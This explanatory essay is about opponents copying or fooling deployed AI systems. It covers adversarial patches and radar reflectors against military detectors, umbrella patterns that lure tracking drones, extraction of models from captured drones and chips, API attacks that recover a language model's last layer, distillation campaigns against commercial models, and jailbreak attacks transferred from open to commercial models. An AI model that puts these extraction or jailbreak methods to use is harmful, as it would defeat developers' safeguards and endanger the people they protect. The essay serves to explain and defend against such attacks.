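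Video also gives the operator many chances to detect the vehicle. Suppose a patch hides the vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The software then detects the vehicle in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues think that is enough for a well-designed program to follow the vehicle's movements.

According to a note in their paper, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. On that assumption, the vehicle has a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames (0.99 to the 300th power). But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcome could change only once a second, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90%. The software would detect the vehicle in just as many frames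 overall, but in bursts about 100 seconds apart. Therefore, 3.3 seconds is close to the best the operator can hope for.

### Radar reflectors and recorded voices

The radar in RAND's scenario builds an image from echoes collected along the aircraft's flight path, and it works at night and through vegetation. An opponent can disturb it with corner reflectors, cheap metal objects that send the radar signal straight back and show up as bright spots. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a one-foot reflector on each vehicle in a set of radar images, the detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

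When the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its score returned to 56. They conclude that reflectors are a poor choice, especially because a bright spot attracts attention and may lead the operator to send a camera. But that score is for vehicles with the reflector in the centre, the same arrangement the detector was retrained on. In KataGo's case, retraining stopped the old attack but not a newly trained adversary. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely by covering it in glare.

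Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from radar and jamming in the Second World War, when the side that recognised and answered a new trick faster gained the advantage. They argue that an opponent can use an attack only once if the operator discovers it, because retraining a model on a specific example is easy. Developing the new software might take days or weeks, and sending it out might take hours. Discovering the attack could take much longer, because it is meant to leave the operator seeing nothing unusual.

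For intercepted radio, the researchers compared a computed attack with cruder ways of disguising a voice. Speaker-recognition software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. The computed attack reduced this to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The computed attack was at a disadvantage because it was built to fool transcription software. Still, if ordinary noise does more damage, an opponent may not need a copy of the system at all. Zhang and colleagues saw newer audio attacks coming close to practical use. One of them, FAKEBOB, requires only the system's answers and succeeded in 70 to 100% of tests through the air, though in laboratory conditions.

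### The umbrella that draws a drone closer

RAND's operator watches from far away and has several kinds of sensor. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on small drones that have neither advantage. These drones use a camera to follow a person, usually from no more than 20 metres away. The researchers, from the University of California, Irvine, presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

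The software in such a drone draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person walks away, the drone flies closer. Xie and colleagues printed computed patterns on umbrellas. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the software draws the box around a small part of the pattern instead of the person, so the drone approaches. The person can then catch it with a net gun or, if it comes close enough, knock it down with the umbrella.

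The researchers first attacked four tracking models with full knowledge of each. For safety, someone carried the test drone by hand, walking forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. The trials started at distances of 6 to 12 metres. Two of the patterns, designed to keep working as the drone approached, brought it within half a metre every time. The perfect scores for coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, are weaker evidence because some trials started closer than that.

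An exact copy helped far more in this test than in RAND's. Xie and colleagues scored the patterns on recorded video by a strict frame-by-frame standard. The patterns designed for a continuous approach scored 54% on average against the model they were made on and 4% against the others. Simpler patterns scored 34% and 13%, so an opponent who is unsure whether their copy is exact may do better with a simpler pattern.

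The team then bought three commercial drones and tried the umbrellas without knowing what software the drones ran. Only one pattern worked, a simple shape roughly like a standing person, and it worked on all three drones. Each drone made ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres on 60% of flights and within 6 metres on 30%, but never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed on 60% and 80% of flights. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests.

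The test included only thirty flights, and the person holding the umbrella was cooperating with the researchers, but an attack developed entirely on stand-ins still brought down finished drones. Memory of earlier frames probably helped the commercial cars in the first section resist road-sign attacks. In a tracking drone it helps the attacker, because once the software has settled on the wrong part of the umbrella, it looks for the person in a small area around that spot.

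The two sets of experiments roughly agree about range. RAND's patches failed above about 100 feet, or 30 metres. The umbrellas worked well at 20 metres, and some might work at 30 or 40. RAND's conclusion therefore still holds for an aircraft watching a vehicle from kilometres away, but it does not apply to a drone that has to come close to do its job. A better lens extends the range of both the drone and the pattern. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a 65-times zoom that can read number plates at about 250 metres, and such a camera can presumably make out a printed pattern too.

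The umbrella would be a bad defence against a drone carrying explosives, since it brings the drone closer. A military opponent would want a pattern that makes the drone lose its target or follow something else, and earlier research has produced such attacks on tracking models. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker who catches a drone can also take it apart and study its software.

### Checking one sensor against another

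An operator with one camera can still check whether the tracking software's output makes sense over time. Xie and colleagues tested a published check, PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when the box does not move and change shape like the object it supposedly contains. It raised the alarm on 61% of their ordinary attacks. They then redesigned the patterns so that the box kept a human shape, and the alarm rate fell to 3%. Another check, which also uses the person's pose, raised the alarm on 52% of the redesigned attacks, but also on 66% of harmless umbrellas. An operator who relied on it would have to accept frequent false alarms or ignore umbrellas altogether.

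It is harder to fool two kinds of sensor with the same object. A printed patch does not fool radar, and a reflector on the roof does not hide a vehicle from a camera. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, or combining what several sensors detect, as one of the main defences. They warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors is not enough, and use a fatal accident to explain why.

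In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's. Nobody was attacking the car, but an unusual sight had caused errors in more than one sensor at once, and a majority vote among the sensors would have failed for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software keep a continuous record of each object and add every new detection to it, whatever the object's current classification.

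They also wrote that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, which was already out of date in 2022. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cao, Wang and colleagues on physical attacks that make an object invisible to a self-driving car's camera and lidar together. Combining sensors still makes the opponent's task harder and rehearsal more expensive, since a copy has to include every sensor and the software that combines them. But many small drones rely on a camera alone because it is cheap and easy to fit, and their operators cannot add another sensor with a software update.

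### DARPA's field tests

None of these experiments involved a military system in the field. *DARPA's SABER*, a programme page from the US military's research agency, describes the operational risks to battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. The programme is meant to find out what those risks are. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) plans two nine-month series of exercises in which a team playing the opponent attacks first a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. The team can combine physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare.

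DARPA will score the attacking team on the cost of its attacks as well as their effect:

**R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)**

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and money needed to produce the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add to 1. A higher R means a more effective team. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed at half the maximum time and cost scores 2, while one that stops the vehicle but takes the maximum time and cost scores 1.5. RAND's argument was largely about cost, so this is a sensible way to test it.

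The exercises should also show how useful a copy is outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. They may receive a surrogate system to practise on, and they will have to deal with several sensors at once.

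The answers will take time. *SAM Daily's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract of about $3.9 million for BAE Systems, which HigherGov (2026) lists as running until the end of January 2028. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. Much of the work is secret, and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish, so outsiders may never see the most useful results.

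## Captured drones and the software inside them

Xie and colleagues had to buy the drones they tested. An army at war often gets its opponent's drones for free, because those that crash, lose their signal or fail to explode come down on its side of the front. The operator of a cheap attack drone never expects to get it back, and has to assume that the opponent will soon have several units of every version, some of them working.

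### Constant Peg and the RQ-170

Air forces rehearsed against foreign aircraft long before those aircraft carried software worth copying. In Constant Peg, a secret US programme that ran from 1977 to 1988, American pilots flew Soviet MiG-17, MiG-21 and MiG-23 fighters against other American pilots over the Nevada desert. The US got the MiGs through other countries that had captured or bought them, but the Air Force has never fully disclosed how. Visiting pilots usually first flew beside a MiG to see how it accelerated and turned, then fought it. They learned, for instance, that the MiG-23 was very fast in a straight line but turned poorly. The Air Force made the programme public in 2006 and says it trained nearly 6,000 aircrew in more than 15,000 flights.

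The aircraft were genuine, but they came without Soviet pilots, so the Americans flying them had to imitate Soviet tactics from whatever intelligence they had. An army that captures an autonomous drone also gets the software that picks the target, because it is on board.

The best-known capture of a drone is much less clear. In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone that looked largely undamaged. The United States acknowledged losing one, and President Obama said it had asked for the aircraft back. Iran said its electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone, while US officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the unit had jammed the drone's link and fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter.

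Iran also claimed to have decoded the drone's data, and in 2013 it broadcast video that it said came from the aircraft. If the video was genuine, Iran could read some of the drone's storage, but not necessarily the flight software. There is better evidence that Iran copied the airframe. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and the Israeli military identified it as a copy of the RQ-170. A similar shape doesn't prove that Iran reproduced the sensors or the software, and there is no public sign that anyone in Iran practised against the software.

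### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

The United States lost one RQ-170, whereas Russia and Ukraine lose drones to each other every day. How much an opponent can learn from a captured drone depends on what the drone does without a pilot.

In March 2025, the Washington research institute CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Its report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers and describes software that takes over part of a flight. One widely used function is last-mile navigation, in which a pilot selects a target on the video feed and the drone's computer flies the final approach. Russian portable jammers cover only 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so a drone that has locked on from farther away can keep going after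 its signal fails. Interviewees said this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

Other Ukrainian modules detect vehicles and people automatically, and some long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 enhanced with AI. People still decided what to strike, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that drones with machine learning generally needed a person to identify targets or retrain the model for new surroundings. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade also tested an autonomous navigation system for ground vehicles during a combat mission.

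Russia seems to have gone further. It has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Its first known combat use was in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to a Ukrainian expert cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

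The best evidence for the V2U's autonomy is that units recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them after launch. Units recovered in June and July had contained mobile-network modems. It is less certain what the software decides. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left a planned mission in May 2025, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians and then attacked. If those drones also carried modems, a person could have redirected them.

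| Drone or module | What the onboard software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian last-mile modules (2025) | Follows the target and flies the final approach | Finds and selects the target |
| Russian Lancet (2026) | Refines the final approach | Selects the target and switches the function on |
| Russian Molniya, standard version (2026) | Follows a moving shape that stands out from its background | Locks on to the target |
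| Russian Molniya, version tested in mid-2026 | Recognises trained categories and chooses an object to hit | Designates an area or a target |
| Russian V2U without a modem (late 2025) | Navigates, searches for targets and selects one | Plans the mission before launch |

Simple drones are far more common than elaborate ones. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and Russia launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. The drone's standard software does not classify targets, so an opponent hardly needs a copy to work out how to confuse it. But more capable software is spreading. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

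### What recovered units have revealed

The most informative capture made public so far came from Zaporizhzhia, where Russia tested its new Molniya between May and July 2026. On 6 July one of these drones flew towards a petrol station and killed three people; Kramer (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall. Specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then chosen a target there.

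The drone's computer was the unencrypted module mentioned in the first section. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists read its stored terrain images, analysed its software, and established that Russia had trained the software to recognise particular categories of object, including petrol station equipment. According to The Insider, the drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks and failed to get round a building on the way. One crash cannot show whether the software would make the same mistake again, but someone able to run it in a simulator could find out by sending it towards the same building repeatedly.

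CSIS reports that code was also recovered from V2Us, and that analysis of it pointed to further versions in development, including one for carrying supplies. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a publicly available object-detection model, retrained for its task. CSIS infers from footage of V2Us flying in groups that they may use the distinctive markings painted on their wings to recognise one another. It cannot confirm this from external observation, but someone with a working copy of the software could test it directly.

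Investigators usually learn more about supply than behaviour from a drone's hardware. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence opened a new version of the Shahed-136 attack drone and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for AI and video. The same computer had turned up in the V2U. The Jetson Orin is a civilian product, so an opponent who extracts a model from one can buy more and run many copies of the model at once.

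### How quickly each side answers the other

Ukraine examines much of this wreckage at a defence ministry institution whose name is secret. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes researchers there taking recovered drones apart, tracing the components and working out what each one does. They had recently found a device that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which might keep a drone on course when its satellite navigation is jammed. They did not yet know whether Russia could deploy it widely.

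The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify the drone again after two or three. If Russia kept that pace, the drone would change one to three times before the countermeasure was ready. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* similarly argues, based on Russia's constant redesign of the Shahed, that advantage increasingly depends on being able to keep changing a weapon after it enters combat.

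Some modifications leave a countermeasure intact, though, as when a drone gets a new navigation sensor but the countermeasure fools its target-recognition software. Software can also change much faster than hardware. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises aircraft by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples for retraining, then updates every station remotely. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of days or weeks for retraining an image model therefore looks realistic, as long as the operator knows what to train against.

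A rehearsed attack works only until the next software update, unless the fault it exploits survives that update. For example, an operator might update the model every ten weeks. If the opponent needs one week to recover a drone running the new version, six to extract the model and find a fault, and one to get the attack to the front, the attack works for two weeks. Recovering drones faster would add less than a week, whereas protection that delayed extraction by two weeks would make the attack useless by the time it reached the front.

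KataGo's developer published every fix. An operator that often loses drones is in much the same position, even though it publishes nothing, because the opponent can recover each fix from the captured drones.

The operator learns from the flights too. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who think Russia's recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones serve partly to train and calibrate its autonomous systems, and the expert cited by Long War Journal thought the same of the V2U in 2025. Only a drone that keeps a link or returns can supply this data. Russia removed the V2U's modem, which made the drone immune to jamming of its control link but also meant that lost drones could send nothing back.

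### Copying, jamming and rehearsing

Armies study captured drones for several purposes, most of which have little to do with rehearsal. One is to copy the design, which gives an army more weapons but doesn't show it how to defeat the original. In *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges that Russia's Garpiya A1 is very probably a reverse-engineered Shahed-136, apparently meant to make attack drones cheaper.

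Another purpose is to jam the drone, which requires knowledge of its radio and navigation equipment. Skydio's X2, a US drone sent to Ukraine, used fixed frequencies that Russian forces could easily block. The National Interest's *How the U.S. Army 'Replicates' Enemy Drones to Destroy Them* describes a five-year US Army contract, worth up to about $440 million, under which the company CACI rebuilds commercial drones and analyses their electronics, data and radio signals. CACI's engineers work with copies, including in flight tests, but the company describes only work on electronics and does not mention searching for faults in a trained model.

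No army is publicly known to have rehearsed against the AI model from a captured drone. Ukrainian specialists apparently had what they would need to do so from the Zaporizhzhia module, but the published accounts describe them only reading the software.

Secrecy could explain this, since an army that found such a fault would want to keep it quiet. The work may also not be worth doing yet. A net or a gun stops many kinds of drone, whereas a printed pattern may work only at short range and against one model. Both sides already use decoys and camouflage, which they can improve by watching what the other side's drones hit. Rehearsal becomes more useful as drones stop relying on radio links, because defenders can no longer stop them by jamming.

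A captured targeting model is more useful for rehearsal than as a weapon. Russia trains its models to find Ukrainian equipment, so Ukraine could not simply load one into its own drones. But it could run the model on thousands of pictures of Ukrainian vehicles under different nets and paint to learn which ones it misses.

An army might be able to do some of this rehearsal without extracting the drone's software. If wreckage shows that a drone uses YOLOv5, the opponent can download the public version, train it on pictures of their own vehicles and use the result as a stand-in. Ukrainian developers also build on public computer-vision models. The deepfake experiments suggest that an attack developed on the stand-in would be more likely to work on the drone if both were built from the same public model.

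### Getting a model out of the hardware

The easiest place to get a copy of a drone's model is unprotected storage. A drone that must work without a link carries its model as a file, and anyone who can read the memory can copy it exactly. Other records may be even easier to get. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, notes that some evidence of a flight is stored on specialised hardware or in specialised databases, but ordinary tools can read much of it once the investigator knows where to look.

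A working copy also has to include the system around the model, and public tools can supply some of that. In *FIRA*, a study of the causes of drone crashes, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues simulated 48 crashes using two widely used open-source autopilots and a public flight simulator. One of the Ukrainian targeting modules runs with the same kind of autopilot.

Even if the storage is locked, an opponent may learn something from the chip while it runs, because a processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculation. Shipman (2024), in *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models*, describes a study called TPUXtract, in which researchers at North Carolina State University used a probe to record these signals from a Google Edge TPU, a chip for running AI models on small devices. They identified the model's layers one at a time by comparing the recording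 for each layer with about 5,000 signatures made on an identical chip and choosing the closest match. They used the layers already identified to decide which signatures to try next.

The study reported 99.91% accuracy in recovering the model's hyperparameters, which are design choices such as the type and size of each layer. That figure doesn't measure how many of the parameters set in training were recovered, or how often the rebuilt model gave the same answer as the original. An opponent who knows only the design still has to train a stand-in on their own data, and in RAND's small test, knowing the design alone helped an attacker very little.

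The method also requires the opponent to know which chip the drone uses, have another like it, and have access to the original while it is running the model. An opponent who captures a drone could meet all these conditions if the drone's computer still starts. An opponent can also imitate a model by querying it through its ordinary inputs, which the next section covers for language models.

### Protecting a drone the operator expects to lose

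Encryption makes stored software unreadable without a key. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that opponents can copy hardware within weeks but that encrypted software slows them down considerably. They gave no figure for the delay, and they sell the software. But a drone cut off from its operator must decrypt its own model, so it has to carry the key. A skilled opponent may find a key kept in permanent storage. The operator can instead load the key before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. If the computer then restarts in flight while the link is jammed, it cannot get the key again, and the drone loses its targeting software.

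Locking a drone's software behind a PIN protects it less than encrypting it. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, requires a PIN before each mission, so troops who capture the drone cannot simply use its targeting. They may still be able to copy the software from storage unless it is also encrypted. Even encrypted software is not fully protected, because the chip has to run the decrypted model and gives off signals that may reveal information about it.

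Erasure removes the model, or just the key, before the opponent can reach it. Deleting a short key is much quicker than wiping a whole model, which matters because a crash may cut the power within a fraction of a second. The operator cannot count on being able to send the erase command, because the drones most likely to be lost are those whose links are jammed. The drone must therefore detect its capture without help. If a long loss of signal triggers the erasure, an opponent can disable the drone by jamming it, but if only an impact does, a drone that lands gently in enemy territory keeps its software.

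Tamper-resistant hardware is designed to detect the capture directly. The processor and memory sit in a sealed case that destroys the key when someone opens or drills it, and that can also keep a probe away from the chip. This protection works without a link, but it adds weight, needs power after the crash and makes repairs harder for the drone's own side. It may also cost too much for cheap drones. CSIS puts the price of one Ukrainian last-mile module, including camera and computer, at $50 to $100, and a protected case could easily cost more. It therefore makes more sense on a large reconnaissance aircraft than on a drone built to crash.

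Operators can also run the most valuable software on a distant computer, so that an opponent who captures the drone gets a camera and a radio. This option protects the software best against capture but performs worst under jamming, because the drone can't use the software when it loses the link. Sending the model to the drone late in its flight would shorten its exposure to capture, but drone links are slow. Huang and colleagues give a typical range of 0.25 to 5 megabits per second. At those rates, a 50-megabyte model would take between 80 seconds and 27 minutes to arrive, even without jamming.

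Jamming, however, pushes operators to put more on board, and an enemy who captures the drone gets all of it. The V2U without a modem is the extreme case, because it must carry everything it needs after launch.

Ukrainian developers prefer small models, which they train separately on small sets of data for particular tasks, mainly because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Small models could also offer partial protection when a drone is captured. If an operator loaded only the model and maps for one mission, an opponent who captured the drone would learn little about other missions. However, a drone carrying a single narrow model cannot switch to another kind of target when its link is jammed.

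### The law on captured AI

International law doesn't seem to prohibit an opponent from studying the software in a captured drone. Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, argues this in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (August 2026). Armies may generally seize enemy military property and study it, as they have long done with tanks, radars and missiles. White sees little reason to treat the software in a lawfully captured weapon differently from the hardware, since both are military property. A state that may dismantle a radar to understand its design may therefore also extract a model and reverse engineer it.

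White thinks that the law was written for objects whose abilities stay roughly fixed, and that a trained model is more like captured experience. The army that captures a model can retrain it, adapt it to other conditions or build it into a different weapon. White also points out that a captured vehicle may contain only part of a system that depends on remote computers, and that an army might get many models by seizing a server, without capturing any weapons.

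Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, raises the harder question. It requires member states to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Russia and Ukraine are members, while the United States and Iran are not. White asks whether a model that a state captures, substantially retrains and puts into service is a new weapon that needs its own review. The original owner's review may be little help once the model has learned from different data. White leaves the question open, and suggests that the existing rules may be adequate if lawyers change their understanding of what capture means.

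Practising against a captured model without fielding it would presumably not raise the question of whether a weapon needs review, because the model never becomes part of the capturing state's weapons. The original operator may face that question more often, because an army that retrains its drones every few weeks to stay ahead of captures has to decide when an update has changed the weapon enough to require another review.

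## Copying a deployed language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The largest models are far too big to run on a drone. Their developers run them in data centres, and customers' software queries them through an API (application programming interface), so an opponent cannot capture one on a battlefield. But an opponent can query the model and imitate it, steal the file that holds its parameters (usually called its weights) or, if the operator built on an open-weight model, download that model.

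### Equal ability and shared faults

An imitation can do a job as well as the original and still be almost useless for rehearsal. Suppose a fielded model and an imitation each fail on 10% of a large collection of tricks. If they fail on the same ones, every trick that works on the imitation also works on the fielded model. If their failures are unrelated, only one in ten does, which is no better than picking tricks at random. The imitation gets the same test score in both cases, so the opponent can't judge from the score how useful it is for rehearsal.

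Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. But these were ordinary exam mistakes, and attackers need mistakes they can provoke on purpose.

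### Recovering one layer through the API

An attacker can recover every parameter of some small networks by querying them, but the methods require very small changes to the input, which are not possible with text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer, but they were the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model through queries.

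For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The last layer produces these scores. It takes a list of h numbers, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights W with one row for each of the l tokens:

**scores (l numbers) = W (l rows, h columns) × internal state (h numbers)**

In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, the final layer takes in 8,192 numbers and produces 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because there are about four times as many scores as inputs, the scores cannot all vary independently.

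A tiny model might have three tokens and an internal state of two numbers. Each answer consists of three scores, which mark a point in three-dimensional space. Because the scores are computed from only two numbers, all the points lie on one plane through the origin. Two answers are normally enough to fix that plane, and every later answer lies on it too, so the opponent can infer that the model's width, h, is 2. With a real model, the opponent collects answers to random prompts until each new answer is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent ones. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, another open model, the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width.

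The position of the plane also reveals the weights, because the columns of W lie in it. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, separates the real directions from rounding errors and gives W × G, where G is an unknown h by h table of numbers. G cannot be recovered from the answers, because an operator could multiply W by G, undo the change in the earlier layers and get the same answers. Similarly, doubling the parameters into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the answers unchanged.

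Commercial APIs don't show customers the model's score for every token. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the scores by combining two API options, one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and one that let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the widths, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

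These prices are low, but the layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, which do more than multiply. An opponent can't run the model with this layer alone, so stealing it doesn't provide a copy to rehearse against.

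OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. An operator could also mislead the opponent by adding dummy weights, as Carlini and colleagues did to make a small model that is 768 numbers wide appear to be 1,024 wide. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on a refinement that leaves much less of G unknown, and shows that the answers can also reveal a bottleneck one layer further down. Finding a bottleneck, however, gives the opponent much less information than the layer's weights would.

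### Campaigns to train on other companies' answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a competitor can do it through the API, although the leading US companies forbid this.

In February 2026 three of those companies described campaigns against their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. Google detected the campaign while it was running. It blamed such attempts in general on private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of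 using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, in a memo to a US congressional committee, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes the memo as linking some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most figures, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

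| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Included above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
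| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals cannot be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the overlap, Alibaba would have averaged more than two million a day from 6 June to the end of July, over three times the rate in the letter's period.

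The counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

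The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies were careless with some of the details. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

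China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July, the ministry had flatly rejected an earlier US accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Some independent researchers also saw a lack of evidence for that accusation (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026), though they commented before Anthropic published its September figures.

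The companies have said less. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations and that DeepSeek did not answer a request made outside office hours. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June letter when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

### What a distilled model is worth for rehearsal

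The campaigns targeted coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. The companies wanted a capable student model and had no reason to care whether it made Claude's mistakes. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. This seriously limits the student's use to an opponent who wants to practise getting past those safeguards, because a model that never learned to refuse a request gives them nothing to overcome. The student also lacks the separate programs that Anthropic runs to detect and block suspicious requests.

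An opponent preparing an attack would choose the questions differently. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) comes closer to such an attack. It imitated commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare passages. It points out that an attacker could use such an imitation to write passages that it ranks too highly in search results, expecting the original to do the same.

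A distilled model may pick up some of its teacher's faults along with its abilities. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same attacks on commercial models. The attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten test requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about half with GPT-4, two-thirds with Google's PaLM 2 and 2% with Claude 2. One of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers suggested this as a reason for the high rates against OpenAI's models.

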